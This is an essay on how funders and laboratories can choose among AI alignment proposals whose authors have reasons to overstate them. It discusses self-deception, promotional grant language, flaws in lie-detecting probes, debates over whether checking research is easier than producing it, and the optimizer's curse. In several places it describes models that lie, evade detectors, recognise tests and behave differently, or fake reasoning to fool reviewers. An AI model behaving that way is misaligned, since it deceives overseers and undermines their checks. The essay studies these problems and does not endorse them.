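# Choosing among AI alignment proposals when their authors have reason to overstate them

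## What is being chosen, who chooses, and how claims get inflated

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. An alignment proposal is a plan or method that its proposer claims will make a system act that way or show whether it does. Researchers have produced many proposals and disagree about which ones work. Nobody has the money or time to pursue them all, so someone has to choose. The proposer (a person, a team or sometimes an AI system) usually knows the proposal better than anyone else but also gains the most if it is chosen.

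Researchers use the word "alignment" in several ways. The definition above follows *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), which measures a system against the intentions of its developer rather than those of its user. One of the paper's examples shows why that matters. It involves reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Training methods like this are the most familiar kind of alignment proposal. OpenAI put GPT-4 through one round of this training to make it helpful and another to make it harmless. When a tester posing as an anti-AI radical tried the version between the two rounds, the model did what its user asked and suggested assassinating named leaders of the field.

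Other proposals try to find out what is happening inside a model without changing its behaviour. A language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. A "probe" is a small classifier that uses some of those numbers to estimate, for instance, whether the model is lying. Still other proposals are theoretical research programmes. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes promising research agendas and sketches a safety case for each, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team then looks for gaps in the sketch and tries to restate them as well-defined problems for existing fields such as theoretical computer science.

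### Two decisions, and two ways to get each wrong

Funders of alignment work include government bodies like the US National Science Foundation, international organisations and philanthropic foundations. Those who decide whether to deploy an AI system are mostly senior staff at the companies that build it and, where the law gives them a say, regulators. Laboratory leaders belong to both groups because they also allocate research budgets.

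A funding decision is a decision to pay for research on a proposal. A reliance decision is a decision to train, deploy or trust an AI system because someone believes a proposal makes it safe. This definition includes training because, as Guest and colleagues point out, a model could cause a catastrophe before its developer releases it.

Either decision can end in false acceptance, where a proposal that does not work is accepted, or false rejection, where one that would have worked is turned down. False acceptance can do far more harm in deployment than in funding. A foundation that funds a hopeless probe loses the grant money, and a few researchers lose a couple of years. A laboratory that deploys a dangerous system because it trusted the same probe may not be able to undo the result. A funder who rejects a sound idea will often never find out, because nobody does the work that would have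 shown it was sound. A laboratory that wrongly distrusts a good method delays a useful system but can look again later.

*Comparing AI alignment approaches to minimize false positive risk* ranks broad approaches to alignment by how they trade off false acceptances against false rejections. It recommends whichever are "conservatively safest", even though this means rejecting more approaches that would have worked. That is reasonable advice for deciding which approaches to rely on, but it would be much too strict for deciding which to fund, since a portfolio in which most projects fail can be well worth its price if one succeeds. The two decisions therefore need different standards.

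The two decisions also affect each other. A funded proposal acquires staff, publications and a reputation, and by the time a laboratory considers relying on it, the grant itself may look like an endorsement. Guest and colleagues describe a related danger in which a technique works well on current systems, people conclude that the risk from AI is generally low, and the technique then fails on more capable systems.

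### Four routes to overstatement

Overstatement here means any claim about a proposal that goes beyond the evidence for it. It can result from deliberate deceit, favourable presentation, self-deception, or selection that favours confident people over those with doubts.

Deceit is the easiest kind of inflation to picture. One case from outside alignment, in research on AI at work, at least raises the suspicion of it. A paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that AI had helped teams at a company with over 1,000 researchers discover 44% more new materials and file 39% more patents. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the same university, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. In May 2025 the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to The Decoder's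 *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The university kept its review confidential, so the public record does not establish fraud. The case does show that a paper can attract wide attention and a Nobel laureate's praise before anyone checks where its data came from.

A proposer can present a method favourably without saying anything false, by leading with the best result, describing the weak one in an appendix and calling the method "fundamental". In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in each of 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science. After adjusting for the applicant's record, the type of grant and several features of the writing, they estimated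 that the chance of funding rose from 11% at the low end of promotional language to 21% at the high end. Some of that enthusiasm may have been deserved, because the more promotional applications also scored higher on a measure of novelty based on how unusual their combinations of references were. But novelty on that measure was not significantly associated with getting funded. Reviewers seem to have responded more to the adjectives than to what the adjectives described, though a correlational study can't settle that.

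A self-deceived proposer believes the inflated claim. Self-deception is hard to study because people normally choose what to argue for, so an advocate's belief may have come before the advocacy. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) avoids this problem by studying debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The 473 debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare. Surveyed just before they spoke, they were already more inclined to believe factual claims that suited their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed only weak signs of the same bias. An hour of hearing the other side did not remove the bias, and neither did raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros. Experienced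 debaters showed less bias in their factual beliefs but no less in their confidence.

Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side, so the habit might persist partly because conviction makes people more persuasive. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to alignment researchers. Unlike student debaters, they get experimental results that can contradict them, but they also argue for one method for years, with their careers tied to it.

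This filter acts on the pool of proposals, so no individual has to exaggerate. A researcher who privately gives an idea a 5% chance may not spend a month writing the application, while one who gives the same idea 50% probably will. Funders then filter the pool again. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half writing at the plain end of the range that Peng and colleagues found, where 11% are funded, and half at the promotional end, where 21% are. The funder picks 55 plain writers and 105 promotional ones, so about two thirds of the winners come from the promotional half, even though nobody has changed how they write. If those winners become the next round's senior staff and reviewers, the tone of the field shifts. Funded applications to the US National Institutes of Health contained roughly 6,000 promotional words per million in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020. This kind of filter and simple imitation could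 both have contributed to the rise.

Of the ways claims get inflated, only deceit requires a dishonest person. A careful presenter can inflate a claim using only sentences they can defend, a self-deceived proposer believes what they say, and filtering can produce an overconfident shortlist even when everyone on it gave their sincere opinion. Appeals to integrity and penalties for lying therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

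The people who choose among proposals also have a stake in the outcome. A laboratory leader who wants to release a product is likely to read a reassuring study less critically than an alarming one. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley". When a system is plainly unsafe, even a selfish developer holds it back, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If the system becomes somewhat safer, deploying it becomes worth the gamble for the company, which collects the profit, but is still a bad bet for everyone else, who would bear much of the damage. An overstated alignment proposal can make a system look safe enough for the company to take that gamble when it is actually more dangerous than that. They also worry about "safety-washing", work that a developer does mainly to look safe. In that case, the same company may both make the proposal and decide whether to accept it.

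### A detector that catches 95% of lies

Suppose a team proposes detecting a model's lies by reading its internal activity, and says its detector catches 95% of them. The claim sounds like a measurement, but a decider can't tell from it which lies and models the test covered, how often the detector flags honest answers as lies, or who ran the test.

The false alarm rate matters most on a first reading, because a detector that flags 95% of all answers at random also catches 95% of lies. Suppose the detector catches 95% of lies with a respectable false alarm rate of 1%, and one answer in a thousand is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so about 9% of its alarms are real. That may be good enough for choosing transcripts for a person to read, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a model lied.

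*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined a probe whose inventors had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe scores each answer, and answers that score above a chosen threshold count as lies. The inventors described using one averaged score per answer, but their released code set the threshold from the pooled scores of all the individual word-fragments in the calibration answers. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate on the same test to 73.2%, though Cooney and colleagues remark that one would not expect such a change to matter much. Nothing suggests bad faith, but researchers may be less likely to recheck their code when a bug raises their headline number than when it lowers it.

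The kind of lie turns out to matter even more. Most tests use prompted lying, where an instruction tells the model to deceive. Cooney and colleagues also trained models to lie unprompted. One had learned to treat every user as a woman: it used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, then denied having any information about the user's gender. The measure they used was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. The probe with the threshold problem scored 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained ones. It had not lost all its signal, since it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold no longer fell in a useful place. A new probe of their own design held up better, dropping from 0.81 to 0.65. (They too were proposers testing their own method, though they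 concluded that it was not good enough for confident claims about what a model believes.)

The older probe's balanced accuracy on prompted lies also varied by model, from 0.64 to 0.95 across 31 openly available models, so a team could honestly report very different numbers depending on which model it chose. A model might also learn to evade detection. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents another method of reading a model's internals, along with a model trained to evade it, and advises auditors to treat the readout as one signal among several.

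### Why nobody can measure the thing itself

Even perfect answers to all those questions would concern a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property of interest. The catch rate on a set of known lies is a proxy, but a laboratory wants to know whether the detector will work on its next, more capable system when that system lies about something important.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which reasonable experts may differ. Checking whether the threshold code matches its description is a crisp task, while deciding what 73.2% on today's models implies about next year's is a fuzzy one. Work on making AI more capable is easier because researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust.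 The equivalent for alignment would be to put the system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of UK AISI's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". When the decision is whether to build a system at all, researchers don't yet have a system to observe.

Testing the next system in a safe setting helps less than one would hope, since a capable model may recognise the test and behave differently. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains that lie detectors are also hard to evaluate, because scoring one requires examples that are definitely lies, and a false statement is not always a lie. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be answering by reflex. A model told to play a con man may be following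 instructions, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere. To show that a model is lying, the tester has to show that it believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set therefore contains only lies that some other method could expose, and leaves out the still undetectable lies that worry a laboratory most.

A proposer can therefore report every number correctly and still overstate what the results show about the future system. No measurement made beforehand can directly check the inference from the proxy to that system, so evaluators have to judge it, and people disagree about whether they do this well.

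## Can evaluators tell a sound proposal from a persuasive one?

Any procedure for choosing among alignment proposals assumes that evaluators can tell, at least better than chance, which ones would work. Agreement among evaluators doesn't show that they can, since they can all make the same mistake. Some people who have worked on alignment for years doubt that evaluators have this ability, while others have plans that depend on it.

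Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argues that without a mature science of AI it is "prohibitively difficult" to build a bureaucracy that reliably separates real solutions from fake ones. Engineers build modern AI systems by training huge networks on huge amounts of data, and they have little idea what functions as motivation inside them. Evaluators therefore have to judge a system by its behavior, which can mislead them. For example, Soares thinks GPT-4's good answers to moral questions, which some people took as a sign of progress on alignment, mostly show that the model can predict what people would say or want to hear, and reveal little about what it would pursue.

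He then imagines that the world has halted AI progress and that officials must decide which teams may continue. One team points out how rarely its model says bad words. Another has tests suggesting that its model can't deceive people yet. A third plans to organise many AIs into a bureaucracy that will solve alignment, and a fourth has arranged incentives so that if one AI turns traitor, another will report it. Soares expects the officials to fail at choosing among these. The sound answer may not be among them, because he thinks it begins with admitting that nobody understands these systems well enough to proceed. The people who want to race ahead also have money, power and status. And a regulator will find it socially hard to keep telling everyone "no" without knowing concretely what insight the teams lack.

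None of this depends much on how clever the officials are. If every proposal is unsound, an evaluator who ranks them perfectly will still put an unsound one at the top. The evaluator should then reject them all, but lobbying and social pressure make that the hardest decision to reach.

Soares does describe conditions under which officials might cope. Researchers would first have to agree that their job was to understand existing systems fully, and several teams would have to demonstrate that understanding. A team might do so by hand-writing a small program that does part of what a trained network does and that nobody previously knew how to write, or by predicting strange failures before anyone ran into them. Once several such teams had competing theories of how larger systems would behave, officials could listen to the scientists' consensus about which theories were most promising and license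 teams to test them. He thinks the task would then be difficult but plausibly solvable. But he warns that the chosen theory would face its most important test when a system first had a real chance to seize power, and theories often fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics, for example, makes very accurate predictions in many domains but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

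A commenter on Soares's essay disputes that theory has to come before capability. By the commenter's account, the Wright brothers spent their time building better gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, and took their own measurements. Once they had a glider good enough to study control on, they solved that problem quickly. If AI resembles flight in this respect, the competing theories Soares wants will come from experiments on capable systems, and those experiments may be dangerous.

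Soares presents his view of regulators as a guess. It concerns licences to build more capable systems, which are reliance decisions, and it is a much weaker argument against funding research. His own conditions call for several teams with rival theories, and those teams will exist only if somebody funds them before knowing which theory is right.

### Is it easier to check an idea than to have one?

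In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research, then using its work to align stronger systems. The plan requires people to recognise good ideas that they could not have produced themselves. Leike thought people could often do this, since he found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one. He added that if people can't judge proposals even with AI help, humans who write their own proposals will also struggle to get anyone to adopt them.

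One commenter objected that choosing strategies because they look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. You can't tell from a high rating alone whether a proposal is good or the reviewer missed its flaws, and this matters more when proposers try harder to get a high rating.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, thought the answer depends on the field. He said that in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can find one, but that in fields that rely on complicated judgements, checking is not much easier. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought fields differ because checking is easy only where there are robust mathematical formulations of the concepts involved,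 which even physics sometimes lacks. Alignment does not yet have such formulations. Christiano replied that people can recognise a robust formulation much more easily than they can invent one, and that even if recognition is hard, that does not make it as hard as invention.

In the discussion of his post, Leike separated two versions of his claim. In the strong version, people can reject every bad proposal, even if they also reject some good ones. He thought this unlikely to hold, though he wasn't certain it would fail for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. In the weaker version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and he was fairly optimistic about that. Rejecting some good proposals is acceptable in his setting because a machine can always produce more, but a funder choosing among human proposals can't count on that.

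Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he traced most of the difference between his outlook and Christiano's to this question. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would find a fault that made his life worse and that he would have paid to fix. He would not have noticed the fault when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to correct it. He expects people who delegate alignment work to end up with similar hidden faults, because they don't know what to pay attention to. A commenter, however, reported that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good features. Wentworth agrees that one could test his claim but thinks this would take a lot of work, because it would require researching many different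 things in depth.

In the discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another reader objected that "verification is easy" and "verification is easier than generation" are different claims. Someone who doesn't know how to make a water bottle can still tell whether one leaks. Wentworth answered that one property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it and they cannot easily verify it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether its notion of "human" carries over to new situations as ours does.

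That answer is a good one when deciding what to rely on. If a system's safety depends on a property that is hard to check, a laboratory gains little from knowing that most of the system's properties are easy to check. The answer is a weaker reason for a funder to hold back, because the funder may want to fund research on exactly that property.

### Counting persuasive documents

A commenter under Leike's post used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the worry about fooling reviewers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 10,000 bits, each long enough to hold about 200 words of ordinary text. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ of those look to a human reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of the promising ones are correct. If a machine picked a promising proposal at random, the chance of it being correct would be 2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 2²⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

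The reviewer can't close that gap by applying the same test again, since every document left in the pool already passes it. Each bit of selection halves the pool, so the machine needs another 100 halvings that select for truth rather than appearance, using evidence other than the reviewer's impression.

The commenter made up these exponents to illustrate the point. When asked whether the persuasive documents would hold up to a week's study by someone like Christiano, the commenter supposed that fewer would pass the longer people studied them. Perhaps 2³⁰⁰ would pass the quick checks of a training process, 2²⁵⁰ a day of Christiano's thought, 2²⁰⁰ a month and 2¹⁵⁰ five years. If 2¹⁰⁰ correct documents remained at every stage, a document picked at random from those that passed the five-year review would still have only about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being correct.

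Christiano disagreed about long evaluations. He thought fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he expected good work to rapidly become the easier route as critics as well informed as the author point out holes. How rapidly would depend on the kind of work. He also thought the counting argument proved too much, because it applies equally to people. It implies that when a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, the result will almost always be persuasive and wrong, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He doubted that the argument captured what matters, since its conclusion is much the same for any evaluator short of near perfection.

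The reply was that human authors don't pick documents at random. They can watch their own reasoning, trust the method that produced the proposal, and lay that reasoning out for others. Faking a whole train of thought is harder for a person than faking a conclusion. An AI might think so differently from people that it could more easily fake a train of thought than produce a real one they could follow.

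The division in the counting argument is correct, but it applies to proposals drawn at random, and almost none worth reading are produced that way. Nearly every plausible-looking ten-digit answer to a long multiplication is wrong, yet a careful schoolchild usually gets the right one. Whether a proposal is likely to be sound depends on how the proposer searched for it, especially how much of the search went into being right and how much into being accepted.

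Another commenter was reassured that human proposals, though they may contain honest mistakes, are unlikely to have been selected to look secure while being insecure. Overstatement weakens that reassurance. If promotional wording helps to win grants, as Peng and colleagues' figures suggest, funders have already selected partly for appearance, whatever the applicants intended. Human proposers with careers at stake probably fall between the truth-seeking researcher and the machine that maximises a reviewer's score. Christiano's remedy of long examination by informed critics suits them well, but few funders could arrange it for every application.

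### Ciphers and philosophy

A commenter under Leike's post cited philosophy and cryptography, two older fields where people examine arguments for a long time, as evidence that informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily. Translating an argument into mathematics is of limited help, because someone still has to argue informally that the mathematical concepts match the things people care about. A proof that a model is "honest", for instance, is only as good as its definition of honesty. The commenter also asked how evaluators who learned to distrust their first impressions and keep looking for flaws would know when it was safe to stop looking and run the system.

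Another participant saw "basically no question" that people can recognise a good cipher more easily than they can design one, and thought the same of attacks on ciphers and good arguments that a mathematical definition is inadequate. People often make mistakes when judging these, but they also make mistakes when inventing them.

The commenter who had raised cryptography responded with the example of AES, a widely trusted encryption standard. Before anyone could design it, cryptographers had to learn how to recognise a good cipher, largely by discovering the attacks it would have to survive, such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message alter the encrypted version. The commenter guessed that acquiring this knowledge took about ten times as much effort as using it to design AES. Cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure. If they ever learned how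 to prove a cipher secure, finding a secure one would be trivial compared with the work that came before.

Checking a new cipher against a list of known attacks takes much less work than compiling the list. Alignment researchers are still compiling their list of the ways a proposal can fail. An evaluator who finds no flaw in a proposal today may have missed a kind that nobody has identified yet, and this could happen even if the proposer were honest.

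The same commenter thought that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy may be the better comparison. That is discouraging, because philosophers have long examined each other's arguments without settling many of the big questions.

### Judging the work and judging how it came about

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to identify where evaluation is likely to succeed. He writes about research done by AI systems, but most of his distinctions also apply to human research.

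A person can check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by working through the physics, or by looking into the authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed the book. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and points out that people usually mix them. A detective may believe an alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same story from a much cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence. A manager may review code well enough to catch innocent mistakes but not bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. The review is still useful if the manager has separate reasons to think the employee wouldn't hide any.

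Carlsmith notes that evaluation has worked well in physics and biology, where hardly anyone was trying to undermine it, so its record there is weaker evidence that it will work when AI systems might be trying to.

With human proposers, the usual problem is self-deception, which is milder and also harder to see. Evaluators look for sincerity, and a self-deceived proposer is sincere. An evaluator who interviewed the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study would have found no fault with their honesty. Better evidence about the team's process would be whether it wrote down its predictions before the experiment, or whether anyone outside the team tried to make the method fail.

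Output-focused evaluation of alignment work has a poor record of producing agreement. Carlsmith cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, that effective altruists had argued for ten years about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Christiano. Yudkowsky considered both of them honest, yet people still couldn't work out who was right. Carlsmith leaves open how much to infer from such disagreements, since the field is young, but they do show that honesty on all sides isn't enough for evaluators to agree on who is right.

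### Scores, experiments and arguments

According to Carlsmith, how hard research is to judge depends on what evaluators can check it against. Research is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as trying to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Evaluators can easily agree on whether the number improved, though it is still a proxy.

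Biologists and physicists also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next, yet they have made clear progress and reached broad agreement. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which expose ideas to contrary evidence, and to mathematics that others can check. He thinks much of alignment research can be evaluated in the same way. One of his examples is the finding that language models become notably misaligned after further training on insecure computer code. A sceptic can rerun that training, change the code and test other explanations, all faster than a biologist who has to wait for cells to grow.

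Carlsmith is most worried about what he calls conceptual research, where experiments and proofs help little and evaluators can only think and argue. His standard examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. In alignment, he includes attempts to define agency, overall safety strategies, and the early proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, but the field's record still makes him pessimistic. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense because physicists could check its predictions. Research can also become easier to judge over time, as debate did once language models were good enough for experimenters to try it.

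A safety case is partly conceptual even if all its evidence comes from experiments, because somebody has to combine that evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. Carlsmith notes that the same is true in nuclear power and aerospace.

Wentworth replied to Carlsmith that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement much more than this division suggests. He had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Anyone who repeated either experiment would get the same figure again. Wentworth thinks one group was mistaken about what it was measuring, because the chemical can clear the gap between the cells well before the cells reabsorb it. A scientist who trusted only experiments would never suspect this and would conclude that biology is messy.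 Wentworth expected some of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research to contain the same sort of error, though he couldn't say which.

Carlsmith answered that he had sorted research by the tools for evaluating it, not by the kind of thinking that went into it. It takes conceptual insight to suspect that an experiment measures the wrong thing, but once someone raises the suspicion, others can test it. Wentworth was not satisfied, because an evaluator also wants to know whether a paper is missing any key idea. The evaluator can usually confirm a gap that an AI reviewer names, but has no way to confirm that nothing is missing when the reviewer reports that the paper looks good. Carlsmith thought that research on AI capabilities faced much the same difficulty, so developers would have commercial reasons to work on the problem, and Wentworth roughly agreed.

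Lie detectors show why Wentworth's point matters, since a test can be repeatable even if it counts role-play as lying. Calling such a proposal "empirical" means that some of it can be tested by experiment, but someone still has to notice and question the assumption that the test measures lying.

Another commenter under Carlsmith's essay argued that experiments help scientists who can work out the truth from indirect evidence convince those who can't. They gather more and more direct evidence until the rest give in, as happened with plate tectonics. Where such evidence is unavailable, bad ideas survive, and their supporters can be promoted and hire people who share them. This makes it hard to appoint evaluators in a conceptual field, because good judges may have no way of proving that they are good.

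Carlsmith suggests ways to measure this ability. Experimenters could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people do better with AI assistance. They could also ask human or AI forecasters about events whose outcomes the experimenters know but the forecasters don't. Both tests require that somebody already know the answer.

Researchers also disagree about how well test results predict behaviour outside the test. Soares imagines trying out Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Carlsmith, answering arguments of this kind, describes a different Bob. He is confident that this Bob won't stab him with a butcher knife, even though he has never handed Bob one. The examples differ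 in whether Bob had a reason to behave well during the test, or gains a reason to behave differently afterwards. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems able to subvert their tests are a crucial problem, but he thinks experiments can help with it. Soares thinks the step from laboratory to reality will rest on an untried theory.

### What an evaluator can check

There is more agreement that evaluators can judge the individual parts of a proposal. Nobody in these exchanges disputes that competent people can check a proof, rerun an experiment or compare a program with its description. For a lie detector, they can check the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the released code, where Cooney and colleagues found a threshold error. Even Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about evaluating most alignment work, makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, because people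 can see the results and verify them. Soares's conditions also depend on demonstrations that outsiders could check, such as a strange failure that a team predicted in advance.

Wentworth and Christiano also accept that people can often confirm a specific flaw once somebody has pointed it out. They disagree about whether anyone can establish that no serious flaw remains. Christiano expects long scrutiny by informed critics to provide much of that assurance for some kinds of work, and Leike hopes that AI assistance will extend that scrutiny. Wentworth thinks evaluators will keep missing whatever they don't know to look for.

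A funder can do much of its work with the checks that both sides accept, by turning down proposals with confirmed flaws and paying for experiments that might expose other flaws. But a laboratory deciding whether to rely on a proposal needs to know that it has no fatal flaw, and nobody has shown how to check that.

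## What choosing the best-looking proposal does to the odds

Suppose evaluators judge alignment proposals fairly well, and their errors average out to zero. A funder who picks the proposal with the highest score should still expect it to be worse than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*.

Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their figures for longer lists: 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty options the gap is about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The gap appears even though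 nobody has exaggerated, because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose errors are large and positive, and the largest error tends to grow with the number of options.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that this happens in general. The proof compares the winner, which has the highest score, with the best option, which has the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its score exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's score does. Because the scores are unbiased, that excess averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the winner. The winner's excess averages exactly zero only if the decider is certain to pick the best option.

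The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decider picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an error in their simulation. Their original article gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05.

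The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a 2026 post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions. If all the scores are equally reliable, the top-scoring proposal is still the best choice, and a funder who picks it has only expected too much from it. A laboratory deciding whether to rely on a proposal has a bigger problem, because its decision depends on how good the proposal is, and the score overstates that.

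### How far to discount a score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the evaluator believed before seeing it. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the combined estimate, called the posterior mean, is

posterior mean = m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (V − m)

Here V is the proposal's score, m is the average true value of proposals of its kind, t is the standard deviation of those true values, and s is the standard deviation of the error in the score. The fraction in brackets is the share of the score's distance from m that the evaluator should believe. If t and s are equal, the share is one half, so a score of 4 against an average of zero implies a true value of about 2, as *How much do you believe your results* explains. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

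Shrinkage can change which proposal wins. Let m be 0 and t be 1. A bold proposal scores 3 with an error of 2, so its fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and its estimate shrinks to 0.6. A well-tested proposal scores 1.5 with an error of 0.5, so its fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and its estimate shrinks to 1.2. The well-tested proposal should therefore win, although its raw score is half as high.

This kind of reversal is likely whenever a shortlist mixes proposals that are easy and hard to judge. Suppose a funder compares ten proposals with an error of 0.5 and ten with an error of 2, all drawn from the same pool of true values. The best score will average 3.4 among the hard-to-judge proposals and 1.7 among the easy ones. After shrinkage, the estimate falls to 0.7 for the best-scoring hard-to-judge proposal and 1.4 for the best-scoring easy one. In alignment, the hard-to-judge proposals are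 probably those that rest mostly on argument.

Speculative work can still be the better choice, because the fraction depends on t as well as s, and speculative ideas may differ more in true value than incremental ones. If t were 3 for the bold proposal, its estimate would be about 2.1 and it would win. A funder can also pay for a small study to reduce the error before committing more. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends doing this for the options that look best, trying to disprove their apparent quality, and then penalising any remaining uncertainty in the final choice.

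### When a higher score is a worse sign

In the formula, a higher score always means a higher estimate as long as the errors are the same size. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this can fail when some results are much less reliable than others and the evaluator can't tell which. In their model, which Liu and Tsay explain in *A normative theory of luck* (2023), performance depends on merit and on how strongly early luck is amplified, for instance by word of mouth. If people differ more in that amplification than in merit, the very top performers are mostly those whose early luck was strongly amplified, and the people just below them have the highest expected merit.

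Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single, so a music label would have done better signing these "second best" acts than those that reached the top 20.

An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with proposals. Suppose m is still 0 and t is still 1, but nine scores in ten have an error of 0.5 and the tenth has an error of 5, perhaps because of a bug or a badly designed test. Nobody can tell which scores have the larger error. A proposal that scores 2.5 then has an expected true value of 1.6, but one that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 0.4. A reliable score almost never reaches 4, so a score that high has probably come from a broken measurement.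 The lie detector with the wrongly set threshold is a mild case of this. An evaluator who sees a very high score should therefore check how the team measured it before believing it.

The result depends on very large errors being more common than very large true values. If some proposals are far better than the rest and the errors are modest, a very high score is a good sign. Alignment researchers have little evidence about which case applies.

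### Inflation by everyone and inflation by some

So far the errors have had no direction. Overstatement pushes scores up, and its effect depends on whether everyone does it equally.

Suppose 800 proposals have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the funder accepts anything above 1.5. About 53 pass. Now suppose every proposer learns to write more persuasively and gains half a point. The ranking doesn't change, so a funder who takes the top 53 picks the same ones. But a funder who keeps the cutoff at 1.5 now accepts about 127, including 74 that would have been rejected before and are no better now.

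Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, presents a general model of review systems in which ranking and fixed bars differ in this way. In one simulation, 100 candidates compete for 10 places while the pool's average quality drifts unnoticed. Ranking obtained 96% of the quality a perfect judge would have obtained, however far the pool drifted. A bar set in advance obtained between 64% and 85%, mostly because it left places empty. This favours ranking when a funder has a fixed budget. But Arbuzov notes that a fixed number of places becomes a disadvantage when a weak pool ought to yield fewer acceptances. A laboratory deciding what to rely on is in that position. It needs a bar because it can't accept the best of a bad batch, but general inflation lets weaker proposals pass the bar without anyone deciding to lower it.

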